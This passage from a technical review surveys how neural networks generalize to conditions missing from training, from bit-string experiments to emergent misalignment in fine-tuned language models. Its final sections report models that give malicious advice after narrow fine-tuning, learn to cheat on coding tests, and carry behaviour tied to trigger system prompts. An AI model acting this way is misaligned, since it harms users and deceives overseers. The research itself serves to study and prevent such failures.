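| x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀ | x₀x₁x₂ = −1 | y | −y |
| Sum of all 15 products of three neighboring bits, in a ring | x₀ = x₁ = x₂ = −1 | y | y + 8 |

*The three targets and what a pure min-degree bias implies for each.*

In the middle row, x₀x₁ = x₂, x₁x₂ = x₀, and x₂x₀ = x₁ on all the training data, so the min-degree interpolator is x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁. On the withheld inputs, where x₀x₁x₂ = −1, each product is instead the negative of the same variable, so the interpolator always gives the negative of the correct answer.

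On all three targets, an encoder Transformer learned a function very close to the min-degree interpolator, and so did a random features model. The Transformer result is more informative because the theorems don't cover Transformers. The random features model leaked slightly because the theorem assumes an unlimited number of inputs and the experiments used only 15.

Two other architectures followed the rule only partly, keeping some of the higher-degree term. They were an ordinary multilayer network with four hidden layers and a mean-field network, which has one hidden layer and is scaled so that its hidden weights move substantially during training. A leakage of 0.25 on x₀x₁ would raise the output at (−1, −1) from −3 to −2, still far from +1.

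Abbe and colleagues also trained the multilayer network on the product of all 15 bits, using only strings with a limited number of −1s. As they lowered the limit, the coefficient of the full product shrank and those of low-degree terms grew. The network was replacing the full product with lower-degree terms that agree with it on the training strings, as the theorem on length generalization implies.

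### Irrelevant inputs and the order of the bits

The theorem for random features assumes a target that depends on only a few of many inputs. The third target above depends on all 15 bits, yet the Transformer still came close to the min-degree interpolator. The preference for low degree can fail when a network has hardly any irrelevant inputs. In one experiment the target was x₀x₁x₂x₃ and x₀ was always +1 in training. When these four bits were the network's only inputs, which leaves eight training examples, the Transformer almost recovered the full product and so would have handled x₀ = −1 correctly. When Abbe and colleagues added a few irrelevant bits, the coefficient of the full product fell rapidly and the network learned x₁x₂x₃ instead.

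They connect this with experiments by Zhou and colleagues, who trained Transformers to compute the logical AND of all their inputs. Those networks didn't learn the min-degree interpolator either. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the networks learned the rule with the shortest program in a language designed to mirror a Transformer's operations.

Abbe and colleagues also trained a Transformer with causal attention, the backward-looking kind that decoders use, on products of two bits out of 16, with one of the two always +1. If the frozen bit flips, a network with leakage α outputs (1 − 2α) times the other bit, while the correct output is −1 times that bit. In an encoder, leakage was negligible wherever the two bits were. With causal attention, it depended on their positions, especially when the network had no position embeddings, the learned vectors that mark each position.

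| Target | Frozen bit | Multiple without position embeddings | Multiple with position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ | x₀ | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| x₀x₁ | x₁ | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| x₂x₈ | x₂ | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₄ | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₅ | 0.06 | 0.98 |

*Output after the frozen bit flips, as a multiple of the other bit, calculated from the average leakage over 10 runs.*

Without position embeddings, the network's outputs are close to zero for two of the placements, so it has mixed the two candidate rules almost equally. In the two-weight model, this corresponds to features of equal strength, s = 1. Position embeddings restored the min-degree preference in nearly every case. These networks differ only in one design choice and in where the relevant bits are, yet their behavior under the unseen condition ranges from ignoring the frozen bit to giving outputs near zero.

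### Inputs with more than two values

The results also change when a bit becomes a number with three possible values. Pushkin and colleagues trained a Transformer on 15 inputs from {−1, 0, 1}, with the target x₁x₂ and at least one of x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 in every training example. The min-degree interpolator is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the Transformer settled on coefficients very close to those of

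½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)

This polynomial has degree 4, so it is a complicated choice by the theorems' measure. It equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂ for all nine pairs of inputs.

| Withheld pair (x₁, x₂) | Correct product | Min-degree interpolator | Learned function |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, −1) or (−1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Whenever one input is 1, the smaller input equals the product, so the rule "take the smaller one" fits all the training data. The rule is easy to state, and its outputs never leave the range seen in training. This agrees with the suspicion that Transformers favor rules with short programs, and that these are also low-degree rules only for some tasks, but one example can't establish it.

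The learning rate also affected this outcome. At 0.00001, the rate at which a Transformer learned the min-degree interpolator for ±1 inputs, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, but the trend suggested that x₁x₂ would have the largest. Abbe and colleagues also stopped training once the loss was low enough, while Pushkin and colleagues continued until the coefficients stabilized, so training time may explain part of the difference in their results. On a simpler task, with the constant target 1 and x₁ frozen at 1, a Transformer with five-valued inputs did learn to ignore x₁.

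On real-valued inputs, random features models with each of four activation functions learned the product task to within a few hundredths of x₁ + x₂ − 1. For the constant target with x₁ frozen at 1, however, the learned function depended on the activation. A ReLU model learned about 0.56 + 0.43·x₁, which gives 0.13 at x₁ = −1, where the correct output is 1. A sigmoid model gave 0.985 at the same point.

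### Correcting the bias with a symmetry

The sum of products of neighboring bits stays the same when all 15 bits rotate by one place, but its min-degree interpolator lacks this symmetry. Abbe and colleagues added a loss term that penalizes the squared difference between the network's output on a random string and its output on a random reordering of the same bits. The Transformer then mostly recovered the missing product x₀x₁x₂, and its average error fell from 8.14 to 0.95.

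The figure of 8.14 is evidence for the min-degree rule. The rule overshoots by 8 on one eighth of all strings, so its average squared error over the whole set is 64/8 = 8.

The remedy requires the designer to know that the task has a symmetry. Here the designer imposed a stronger symmetry than the true one, since an arbitrary reordering of the bits usually changes the correct output. The remedy also relies on unlabeled inputs with the missing condition. The random strings in the penalty included some with x₀ = x₁ = x₂ = −1, so the network processed such strings during training but never received the correct answers for them. The method therefore suits cases where someone can produce inputs with the missing condition but can't label them.

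### New combinations of familiar parts

With x₀ = x₁ = −1 withheld, each bit is −1 in some training examples and only the combination is new. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studies this situation for inputs made of several parts, each with any number of possible values, such as a pair of digits or a context together with two objects. The theory covers kernel models, the weighted sums of fixed features that approximate very wide networks. It assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share.

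They prove that such a model can only add up values. It assigns one value to each part and one to each conjunction, meaning a combination of parts, that occurred in training. For a new pair of familiar parts, the conjunction has no value of its own, so the output is

f(first, second) = f₁(first) + f₂(second)

The min-degree interpolator computes the unseen output of two bits the same way, but the interpolator result requires the number of inputs to grow without limit, while this result holds exactly for any number of parts.

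Some tasks are impossible for a model of this kind. Suppose that A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model must output a positive number for two members of the same group and a negative one otherwise. If the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all missing from training, the outputs must satisfy

f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)

because both sides add up the same four values. The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so at least one answer has the wrong sign however the training went. A person could get all four right by reasoning that A equals B and B equals C. Ordering tasks, where A > B and B > C imply A > C, are solvable, since a model can give each item a rank and subtract.

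### Memorization leak

Even on tasks that suit an additive model, training may find the wrong values. Suppose the parts are whole numbers from −4 to 4 and the correct output is their sum. The training set contains every pair in which at least one number is 0. From these pairs, the model could learn each number's value exactly and then add any two.

But the pair (3, 0) also has its own conjunction feature. As in the two-weight model, gradient descent divides the required output of 3 between the part "3" and this conjunction in proportion to their squared strengths. Let S₁ be the squared strength of a part and S₂ that of a conjunction, scaled so that 2S₁ + S₂ = 1. With S₁ = 0.4 and S₂ = 0.2, the part gets two thirds of the output.

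| Pair | In training | Correct sum | From the first number | From the second number | From the conjunction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | Yes | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 4) | Yes | 4 | 0 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |
| (3, 4) | No | 7 | 2 | 2.67 | 0 | 4.67 |

The model outputs 4.67 for 3 + 4, because what it stored in the conjunctions (3, 0) and (0, 4) is of no use for the new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. For a training set that contains all pairs with at least one of p given numbers, they prove that the output is too small by a constant factor, which is equivalent to

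m = p·S₁ / (p·S₁ + S₂)

(provided the p numbers, and all the numbers together, average zero). A part's value helps with p training pairs and a conjunction with only one, so more training pairs shift weight toward the parts. The factor is 0.67 for p = 1, 0.86 for p = 3 and 0.91 for p = 5. It is the same whether the new numbers lie between the p given ones or beyond them.

### Shortcut bias

The other failure appears in tasks where one part of the input determines which other part matters. Each input has a context and two objects, and each object belongs to category 1 or 2. The answer is the first object's category in context 1 and the second object's category in context 2. In the hardest version, training omits every input whose first object is in category 2 and whose second is in category 1.

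| Categories of the two objects | In training | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 1 | No | 2 | 1 |

A model can get four of the six training answers right from the context alone, by answering 1 in context 1 and 2 in context 2. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for the missing combination in both contexts. A kernel model with strong features for single parts and for full conjunctions uses the shortcut for most of the data and memorizes the exceptions. A kernel model with strong features for pairs, such as "context 1 with this first object", learns the real rule.

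In Lippl and Stachenfeld's calculations, every model got either all or none of the withheld inputs right, depending on the network's depth and activation function. In an easier version, training left out 4 of the 36 pairs of objects instead of 9. The context alone then predicted 9/16 of the training answers, and models with a much wider range of feature strengths succeeded.

Depth makes memorization more likely in these models. With more random ReLU layers, the features represent full conjunctions more strongly and single parts more weakly. In the limit of infinite depth, only the full conjunctions remain, and the model becomes a lookup table that can fit any training set but cannot generalize to new combinations.

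### How far deep networks follow the additive theory

Lippl and Stachenfeld then built the same tasks from images. Convolutional networks received pairs of handwritten digits, while residual networks and Vision Transformers (Transformers for images) received pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers trained every layer of these networks, so the architecture did not force them to add values. An additive formula still predicted their outputs on withheld combinations well.

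On the sum task, the outputs were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the theory implies, though the relation was noisier for the two photograph models. Larger training sets reduced the shrinkage. Moving the two digits farther apart also reduced it, because a convolutional layer processes small neighborhoods and combines distant digits less. On the context task, all three kinds of network scored above chance on the easier versions and below chance on the hardest one, where the shortcut gives wrong answers.

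The deep networks match the theory only qualitatively, and Lippl and Stachenfeld give no bounds on how far a network may depart from it. The theory doesn't explain why, with four known numbers, the networks shrank their outputs more when the new numbers lay outside the known range. The effect of distance was much weaker for Vision Transformers, and the photograph models did not fit their training data perfectly. An additive model can also solve all of these tasks in principle, so they don't show what a deep network does with a task that an additive model can't solve, such as the one about groups.

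### Changing the activation function

If the architecture causes a preference for simple functions, changing the architecture should change what a network does under an unseen condition. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by using a program to design the activation function. They represented the function as straight lines connecting about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the points so that newly initialized networks would do better on validation data.

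One test used images that join a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, the digit and the photograph always belonged to matching classes, so either was enough to identify the class. At test time, one of the two was random. A network with ReLU units relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. A network with an activation function optimized for photographs relied more on the photograph, although the training images were the same.

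The result shows that an architectural choice can decide between two fits, but the method still needed information about the missing condition to get the right behavior. The outer loop used validation images in which the digit and photograph disagreed to determine the shape of the activation function, though those images never changed the weights directly. Accuracy on photographs also stayed below that of a ReLU network trained on unambiguous photographs, and with enough training steps the networks again came to rely mainly on the simpler features.

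The learned activation functions also show which tasks suit the usual bias. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, with almost no gain in accuracy. On 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly, learned activations produced less smooth functions and eliminated the gap between neural networks and decision trees. Some of these datasets favored simple functions and others complex ones, so a network with one fixed preference will predict well for some conditions missing from training and badly for others.

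### Low sensitivity and noisy inputs

Transformers' preference for low-sensitivity functions can also prevent them from learning a rule when training inputs contain errors. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) generated random bit strings, computed a label from each one, and then flipped each bit with some probability. The networks were trained on the altered strings with the original labels and tested on unaltered strings. Any string can occur in training, but its label there may be wrong.

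Noise in the inputs can make the best predictor differ from the true rule. Consider a rule that outputs 1 if at least two of four bits are 1, and suppose each bit flips with probability 0.32. If a noisy string has exactly one 1, the original had at least two with probability 54%, so the best guess is 1, although the rule gives 0 for the same string without noise. The best guess is 0 only for a string with no 1s. The best predictor for noisy data is therefore wrong on 4 of the 16 clean strings, and its average sensitivity is 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the rule.

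Peters and colleagues trained Transformers on 3,200 random functions of 5 to 8 bits. The networks usually came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but failed to recover the original rule. The failures grew with the gap in sensitivity between the rule and the best noisy predictor. But a larger gap in sensitivity usually comes with a larger gap in accuracy, and a network that minimizes its loss will then learn the wrong function whatever its bias.

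To separate the two causes, the experiment used a rule that was almost as accurate on noisy data as the best predictor but much more sensitive. Transformers learned the low-sensitivity function. They recovered the original rule when an added loss term rewarded sensitivity, but only if the term's strength was within a narrow range. (The paper's abstract describes the term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula and the result fit a reward.) This supports a role for the bias, since a small reward for sensitivity was enough to change which function the transformers learned.

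The problem doesn't arise for a few rules, including parity and the majority of an odd number of bits, because each rule is itself the best predictor for noisy data. On sparse majorities of this kind, the median of 300 Transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise. LSTMs' weaker preference for low sensitivity did not help them recover the harder rules, because they memorized the training data.

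### Runs that differ only in the random seed

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much of the behavior under an unseen condition comes from chance.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. Their accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. It ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the words match but neither sentence implies the other. The training data contain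 few such pairs, so a rule based on shared words fits them nearly as well as the correct rule.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in image classifiers in their paper on underspecification. Networks that differed only in their seeds were almost equally accurate on standard test images, but their accuracy varied much more on corrupted images. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* that on artificial tasks with inputs longer than those in training, scores can fall into two separate groups across seeds, so the average is close to the score of hardly any individual run.

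The experiments on bits look much more stable. In the causal Transformers of Abbe and colleagues, leakage varied between runs with a standard deviation of at most 0.05. The two-weight model accounts for both findings, since its starting weights matter little when the frozen feature is weak. In the two placements where the candidate rules mixed almost equally, the average multiples were −0.10 and 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If only the sign of the output mattered, some of those runs would have produced opposite answers despite having nearly the same coefficients.

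Chance can also determine whether a network learns a rule at all. When Peters and colleagues trained networks on the parity of 4 bits out of 20, a large fraction of the runs failed for both Transformers and LSTMs. The result of a single test on one trained network may therefore reflect its random seed.

### Agents that run past the coin

The coin experiment from the first section is the best-known case of a frozen condition in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran it on CoinRun, a video game with program-generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach the coin, which was always at the far right end in training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but often ran past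 the coin to the end of the level.

The experimenters also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. A small percentage of such levels made the failure much less frequent. In the linear models discussed earlier, rare counterexamples take many training steps to have an effect, but these agents trained for very many steps, so even rare levels had time to change their behavior.

In another of their experiments, agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and mostly went for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the task and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. They found that the apparent preference for color arose because the agents had learned to detect the goal in one particular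 color channel of the image, and that the preference could change when they repeated the training with another seed. Agents in Brown and Young's mazes had favored shape. Together, these results don't support a general rule about which visual feature an agent will follow.

An agent can also pursue the intended goal in some situations and a different one in others. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that had learned to find cheese in the top right part of mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right corner in others. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location, and changing these channels partly steered the agent. The network therefore tracked the intended goal, although this tracking did not always control its behavior.

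### From small tasks to large models

If a network with 15 inputs fits its training data perfectly and then gives the opposite of every correct answer under the withheld condition, a perfect fit can't by itself guarantee correct behavior in a larger network either. But the rates and sizes of these failures don't generalize in the same way, since changing the activation function, learning rate, position of a bit or number of possible values was enough to alter them.

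Some differences between small and large models have opposite effects on the preference for simple functions. A language model has far more inputs that are irrelevant to any given question, and irrelevant inputs strengthened the min-degree preference in Abbe and colleagues' experiments. But where the small models receive +1s and −1s, a language model's first layer gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a learned list of numbers, so training helps set how strong each feature is. Teney and colleagues speculate that this first layer may account for some of Transformers' flexibility, since it can be as irregular as the data require while the later layers keep a preference for simple functions. The small experiments measure the degree of a learned function in the original bits, which has no obvious counterpart in a language model.

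The training also differs. The networks trained on 15-bit inputs saw every permitted input and fitted them all. A language model sees only a tiny sample of possible texts, the sample contains errors, most texts have several reasonable continuations, and the loss never reaches zero. The noise experiments are closer to this situation in one respect, and they show that a Transformer can reach nearly the lowest achievable loss and still have the wrong rule for clean inputs. However, Peters and colleagues note that the effect needed high noise rates, which natural data may not have.

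The most transferable finding is probably that networks respond to a new combination by adding up values for its parts, because this appeared in kernel theory and, more roughly, in three kinds of deep network with real images. Lippl and Stachenfeld didn't test language models, and every network in their experiments learned its task from scratch, so the parts had only the meanings that the training set gave them. A large pretrained model already has features for many combinations that a narrow training set lacks, so it need not add up values in the same way.

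## Fine-tuned language models: reuse of what pretraining taught

A language model learns its features in pretraining, by predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning adds only a few thousand examples of some task or style, so a condition absent from them may have been common in pretraining. For example, a model fine-tuned only on questions about cars has already been trained on texts about crime, marriage and medicine.

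In the exactly solvable models, the starting weights were random and added noise to the output under an unseen condition. A pretrained model's starting weights already produce sensible text, so wherever fine-tuning has no effect, the model keeps its pretrained behavior. Pretraining also determines how strong each feature is, and feature strength determined how much the two-weight model learned through a constant and how much through a switch.

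The same division applies when the fine-tuning data covers a single topic. Suppose every example is a bad answer to a question about cars. The model can fit these examples by strengthening a general feature, which makes its answers worse on every topic, or a feature that acts only on questions about cars. In the two-weight model, the general feature corresponds to the constant, and the car feature to a switch that equals s in training and 0 elsewhere. As in the earlier example, the share of the change that appears on other topics is 1/(1 + s²), so it shrinks as the car feature gets stronger.

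The formula cannot predict real rates because language models are not linear and fine-tuning rarely uses plain gradient descent. But it suggests checking in the experiments how strong the general feature is compared with the specific one, and whether any training example distinguishes the two.

### Default answers to unfamiliar questions

On unfamiliar inputs, networks trained from scratch tend toward the optimal constant solution for their whole training set. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, identified a narrower default in fine-tuned language models. If the pretrained model already associates a question with its answer, fine-tuning only has to bring that answer out. If it doesn't, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to give a response that does reasonably well across all the unfamiliar examples. They call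 this a "blind guess" and predict that the model will fall back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

To measure how familiar each question was to Llama 2 7B, they showed the model a few solved examples followed by the question before any fine-tuning. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, they used the probability the model gave to the correct letter. They then fine-tuned copies of the model with different target responses or different rewards.

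| Task and training | What varied | Change as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, target responses | Answers spread evenly over A to D | Toward equal probabilities for all four letters |
| MMLU, target responses | Unfamiliar examples: half B, half C | Toward half B and half C |
| TriviaQA, target responses | True answers throughout | More wrong answers |
| TriviaQA, target responses | Unfamiliar examples: "I don't know" | More "I don't know" |
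| TriviaQA, target responses | As many "I don't know" responses, placed at random | No such change |
| Both, rewards | +2 if right, −3 if wrong, −3 for abstaining | More random guesses |
| Both, rewards | +2 if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | More abstentions |

*Fine-tuning variants of Llama 2 7B and their behavior on held-out questions.*

The important control is a model trained on as many "I don't know" responses as the model that learned to abstain, but with those responses placed at random, regardless of what the model knew. The abstaining model can succeed on new questions only if something in its activations distinguishes questions it can answer from questions it can't. Fine-tuning apparently linked "I don't know" to a feature that pretraining had already produced.

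As with the image-classifying agents that could abstain, the rewards determine which default earns more reward. A random guess among four letters earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0.

Kang and colleagues used this to make longer texts more accurate. A reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general when the unfamiliar examples in its training data were all correct. They therefore trained a reward model on texts sampled from Llama 2 7B itself, so that most of the unfamiliar examples would be false and earn low scores. In biographies, 64% of the facts were true after reinforcement learning with this reward model, compared with 53% for a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts and 47% with no reinforcement learning. For film and book plots, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.

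All of these experiments fine-tuned the same pretrained model for one narrow purpose at a time. The hypothesis covers only questions about which the model knows nothing, and Kang and colleagues leave open what happens when it knows something but not enough.

### Answers built from associations

Later work has found wrong answers that, unlike blind guesses, depend on the content of the question. Suppose the fine-tuning texts say that several people live in a certain country and code in Java, and that Raul lives there too. A fine-tuned model may then answer Java when asked which programming language Raul uses. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model combines separate training statements, none of which appears in the prompt. They argue that it produces both correct inferences and invented facts, depending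 on whether the two properties are actually related.

One study fine-tuned five models on invented names. Every name came with a fact, such as a city, but only 20% also came with the partner property, such as a language. For the other 80%, the study ranked the expected partner among ten candidates by its probability, with 0 for first place. A random order would give an average rank of 4.5. A model that recognized the right kind of answer but guessed among the five candidates of that kind would average 2.

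With real pairs, such as Paris and French, the average rank was between 0 and 0.13 in all five models. The other pairings were arbitrary: cities with the wrong languages, countries with programming languages, professions with colors, and sports with music. The average rank was below 1 in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and arbitrary pairing, and above 2 in three. Models often extended an arbitrary association after a few examples, but not reliably. Qwen-2-7B had an average rank of 4.55 for cities with the wrong languages, where pretraining had taught it different pairs.

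To study the mechanism, Huang and colleagues analyzed two versions of a one-layer Transformer. One stores the link from names to answers in a single weight matrix, and the other stores it as a product of two matrices. Both can represent the same functions, and both fitted a training set of 80 names perfectly, but only the two-matrix version gave the right partner properties for names that had appeared in training without them.

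A small grid shows why. The rows are a fact and its partner property, the columns are two names, and training fixes every entry except one:

| | Name seen with both | Name seen with the fact only |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 1 | 1 |
| Partner property | 1 | x |

Gradient descent on a single matrix favors the smallest sum of squares, 3 + x², so x = 0 and the network learns nothing about the missing entry. This is the minimum-norm solution again. With two matrices, gradient descent favors the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the strengths of the separate patterns that add up to the matrix. For this grid, the square of that norm is

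3 + x² + 2·|x − 1|

which is smallest at x = 1, where both columns are copies of one pattern. With four names of the second kind for each of the first, as in the 20% experiment, the same calculation gives x = 0.5. That is weaker than the trained entries but still positive, and it agrees with the lower bound that they prove for the gap between right and wrong answers.

The theorem assumes a single layer with fixed attention weights, so it is only a candidate explanation for large models. It also involves no pretraining, since the network reuses a pattern from elsewhere in the same data. A pretrained model already has many such patterns before fine-tuning.

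### Emergent misalignment

The spread of bad advice in OLMo 3 7B, described in the first section, followed an earlier result with insecure code. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on code with deliberate security flaws. They named this effect emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning set contained only answers to 6,000 requests for Python code.

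*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a replication on GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model scored 13.4 percentage points worse than the original on a test of alignment, 19.5 points worse on TruthfulQA (a test of false beliefs), and 23.1 points worse on deception.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) extended the result beyond code. The researchers wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained models on them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. An automatic grader judged the models' responses to 44 unrelated prompts, counting only malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts as misalignment. Every data set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and the correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing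 a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, partly because models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave satirical responses, which the grader didn't count.

Misalignment spread even when only some of the training examples were bad. In data sets of 6,000 examples, it appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure.

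### Why the general change is easier to learn

Wang and colleagues tested whether the misalignment came from malice in the wrong answers themselves, which a language model had been instructed to write. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers and returned only a number for each. Broad misalignment still appeared. A single number carries very little information, so they concluded that the general change must be "easy to specify", probably because the model already represents it.

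To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into a very large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity during pretraining text, so its features describe what pretraining had taught. They then took three steps:

- They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity rose most on the test prompts.
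- They added each feature's direction to the activity of the original GPT-4o, an intervention called steering, and recorded which ones made its answers misaligned.
- They subtracted the strongest of these from the misaligned models, and the misalignment fell.

Ten features remained. The most effective one, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds in pretraining text mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity distinguished every misaligned model in the set from every aligned one. In mixed data sets, its activity rose with as little as 5% wrong answers, before any misaligned answer appeared in the tests.

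On this account, pretraining gives a model features for many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character reduces the training loss by making bad car advice more probable, but it also brings out the character's other habits. In the formula from the start of this section, the character is a strong general feature and "bad advice about cars only" is a weak specific one. However, training on insecure code and training on wrong advice led to different mixtures of bad behavior, and no single feature's effect matched any of them.

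Attempts to reverse the change suggest that the general misalignment and the specific habit of writing insecure code are partly separate. In the model trained on insecure code, 35 small steps of fine-tuning on secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice cut them to 0.5%. But even after the longer run of health advice, the model wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

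Two further studies support a role for what the model learned earlier. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well with less general misalignment, and found no strong example. The model's activity on test questions before the narrow fine-tuning also predicted how aligned its answers were afterwards. In Askin's synthetic experiments, misalignment spread further across topics on tasks the model had previously learned well than on tasks it had learned poorly, because a well-learned task gives fine-tuning a shared feature to change.

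Insecure-code training does not make every model broadly misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports the same insecure-code test on 12 open models from four families, with two training runs each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly misaligned in both runs, and three others did so in one. Misalignment may also seem weak because the test prompts differ from the training context. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o models trained on mixtures containing insecure code gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions when the prompt was wrapped in a code template or included a note about a Python programmer than without either. Some of the misalignment depended on the training context, so a test with plain questions underestimated it.

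### Behavior trained under one system prompt

Many developers fine-tune with a fixed system prompt, a text that comes before every user message and sets the model's role. All other system prompts are then conditions absent from fine-tuning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for when a behavior trained under one prompt also appears under others. It holds that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents without instructions, which also influences its behavior under every other persona. On this account, fine-tuning under a prompt close to the default changes this shared persona, so the behavior spreads to other prompts. If the prompt is distant from the default, fine-tuning changes a part specific to that prompt's persona, and the behavior stays there.

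One study tested whether a system prompt's effect on a pretrained model predicts how closely a fine-tuned behavior stays tied to that prompt. It used 120 fine-tuned models, covering two pretrained models, 15 system prompts and four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong solutions, and cheating on coding tests. Before fine-tuning, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and measured how far this average lay from the one without a system prompt. Greater distance correlated with narrower behavior after fine-tuning, measured as the rate under the training prompt minus the average rate under other prompts. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

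A correlation could have other causes, so they also moved prompts closer to the default. They first trained the model, under a "playful mentor" prompt, to reproduce its default responses to web texts, then taught it the behavior. Narrowness fell from 18.5 to −0.1 points for cheating on tests and from 26.0 to 5.6 for agreeing with wrong solutions. But a control that aligned two unrelated prompts with each other also changed narrowness, raising it to 26.0 for cheating and lowering it to 16.9 for agreeing. Shifts of eight or nine points can therefore occur without the proposed cause, though the drops from moving prompts closer to the default were about twice that size.

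In the clearest test of leakage, separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained on 6,000 conversations with risky financial advice, one copy for each of four triggers. The trigger was the system prompt in every conversation. The copies were then asked general questions outside finance under six system prompts: the training trigger, no added prompt, a generic assistant prompt and three personas.

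| Trigger | Under the trigger | Other five prompts | Under the trigger, regularized | Other five prompts, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code string | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| An unusual persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| A string of digits | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

*Misaligned answers to general questions, from Zhao and colleagues.*

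When no further measures were taken, the model gave misaligned answers almost as often without the digits as with them. Behavior learned with the unusual persona spread least to other contexts, which fits the idea that behavior learned in a distant context stays there.

The regularizer is an extra loss term that penalizes any change in the model's responses to prompts without added instructions, but leaves responses under the trigger free to change. In the two-weight model, this also requires the output to stay at 0 when the switch is off, so the constant has to be 0 and the switch has to produce the whole change. Although the term applied only to prompts without added instructions, misaligned answers became rare on the other prompts too. Even if all the remaining misaligned answers had come from the four prompts the term did not cover, the average rate on those prompts would be below 6%.

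In another test, the regularizer was less effective at confining the learned behavior to the training prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B learned to cheat on coding tests under a generic assistant prompt, the regularizer cut cheating under other prompts from 87.1% to 24.5%.

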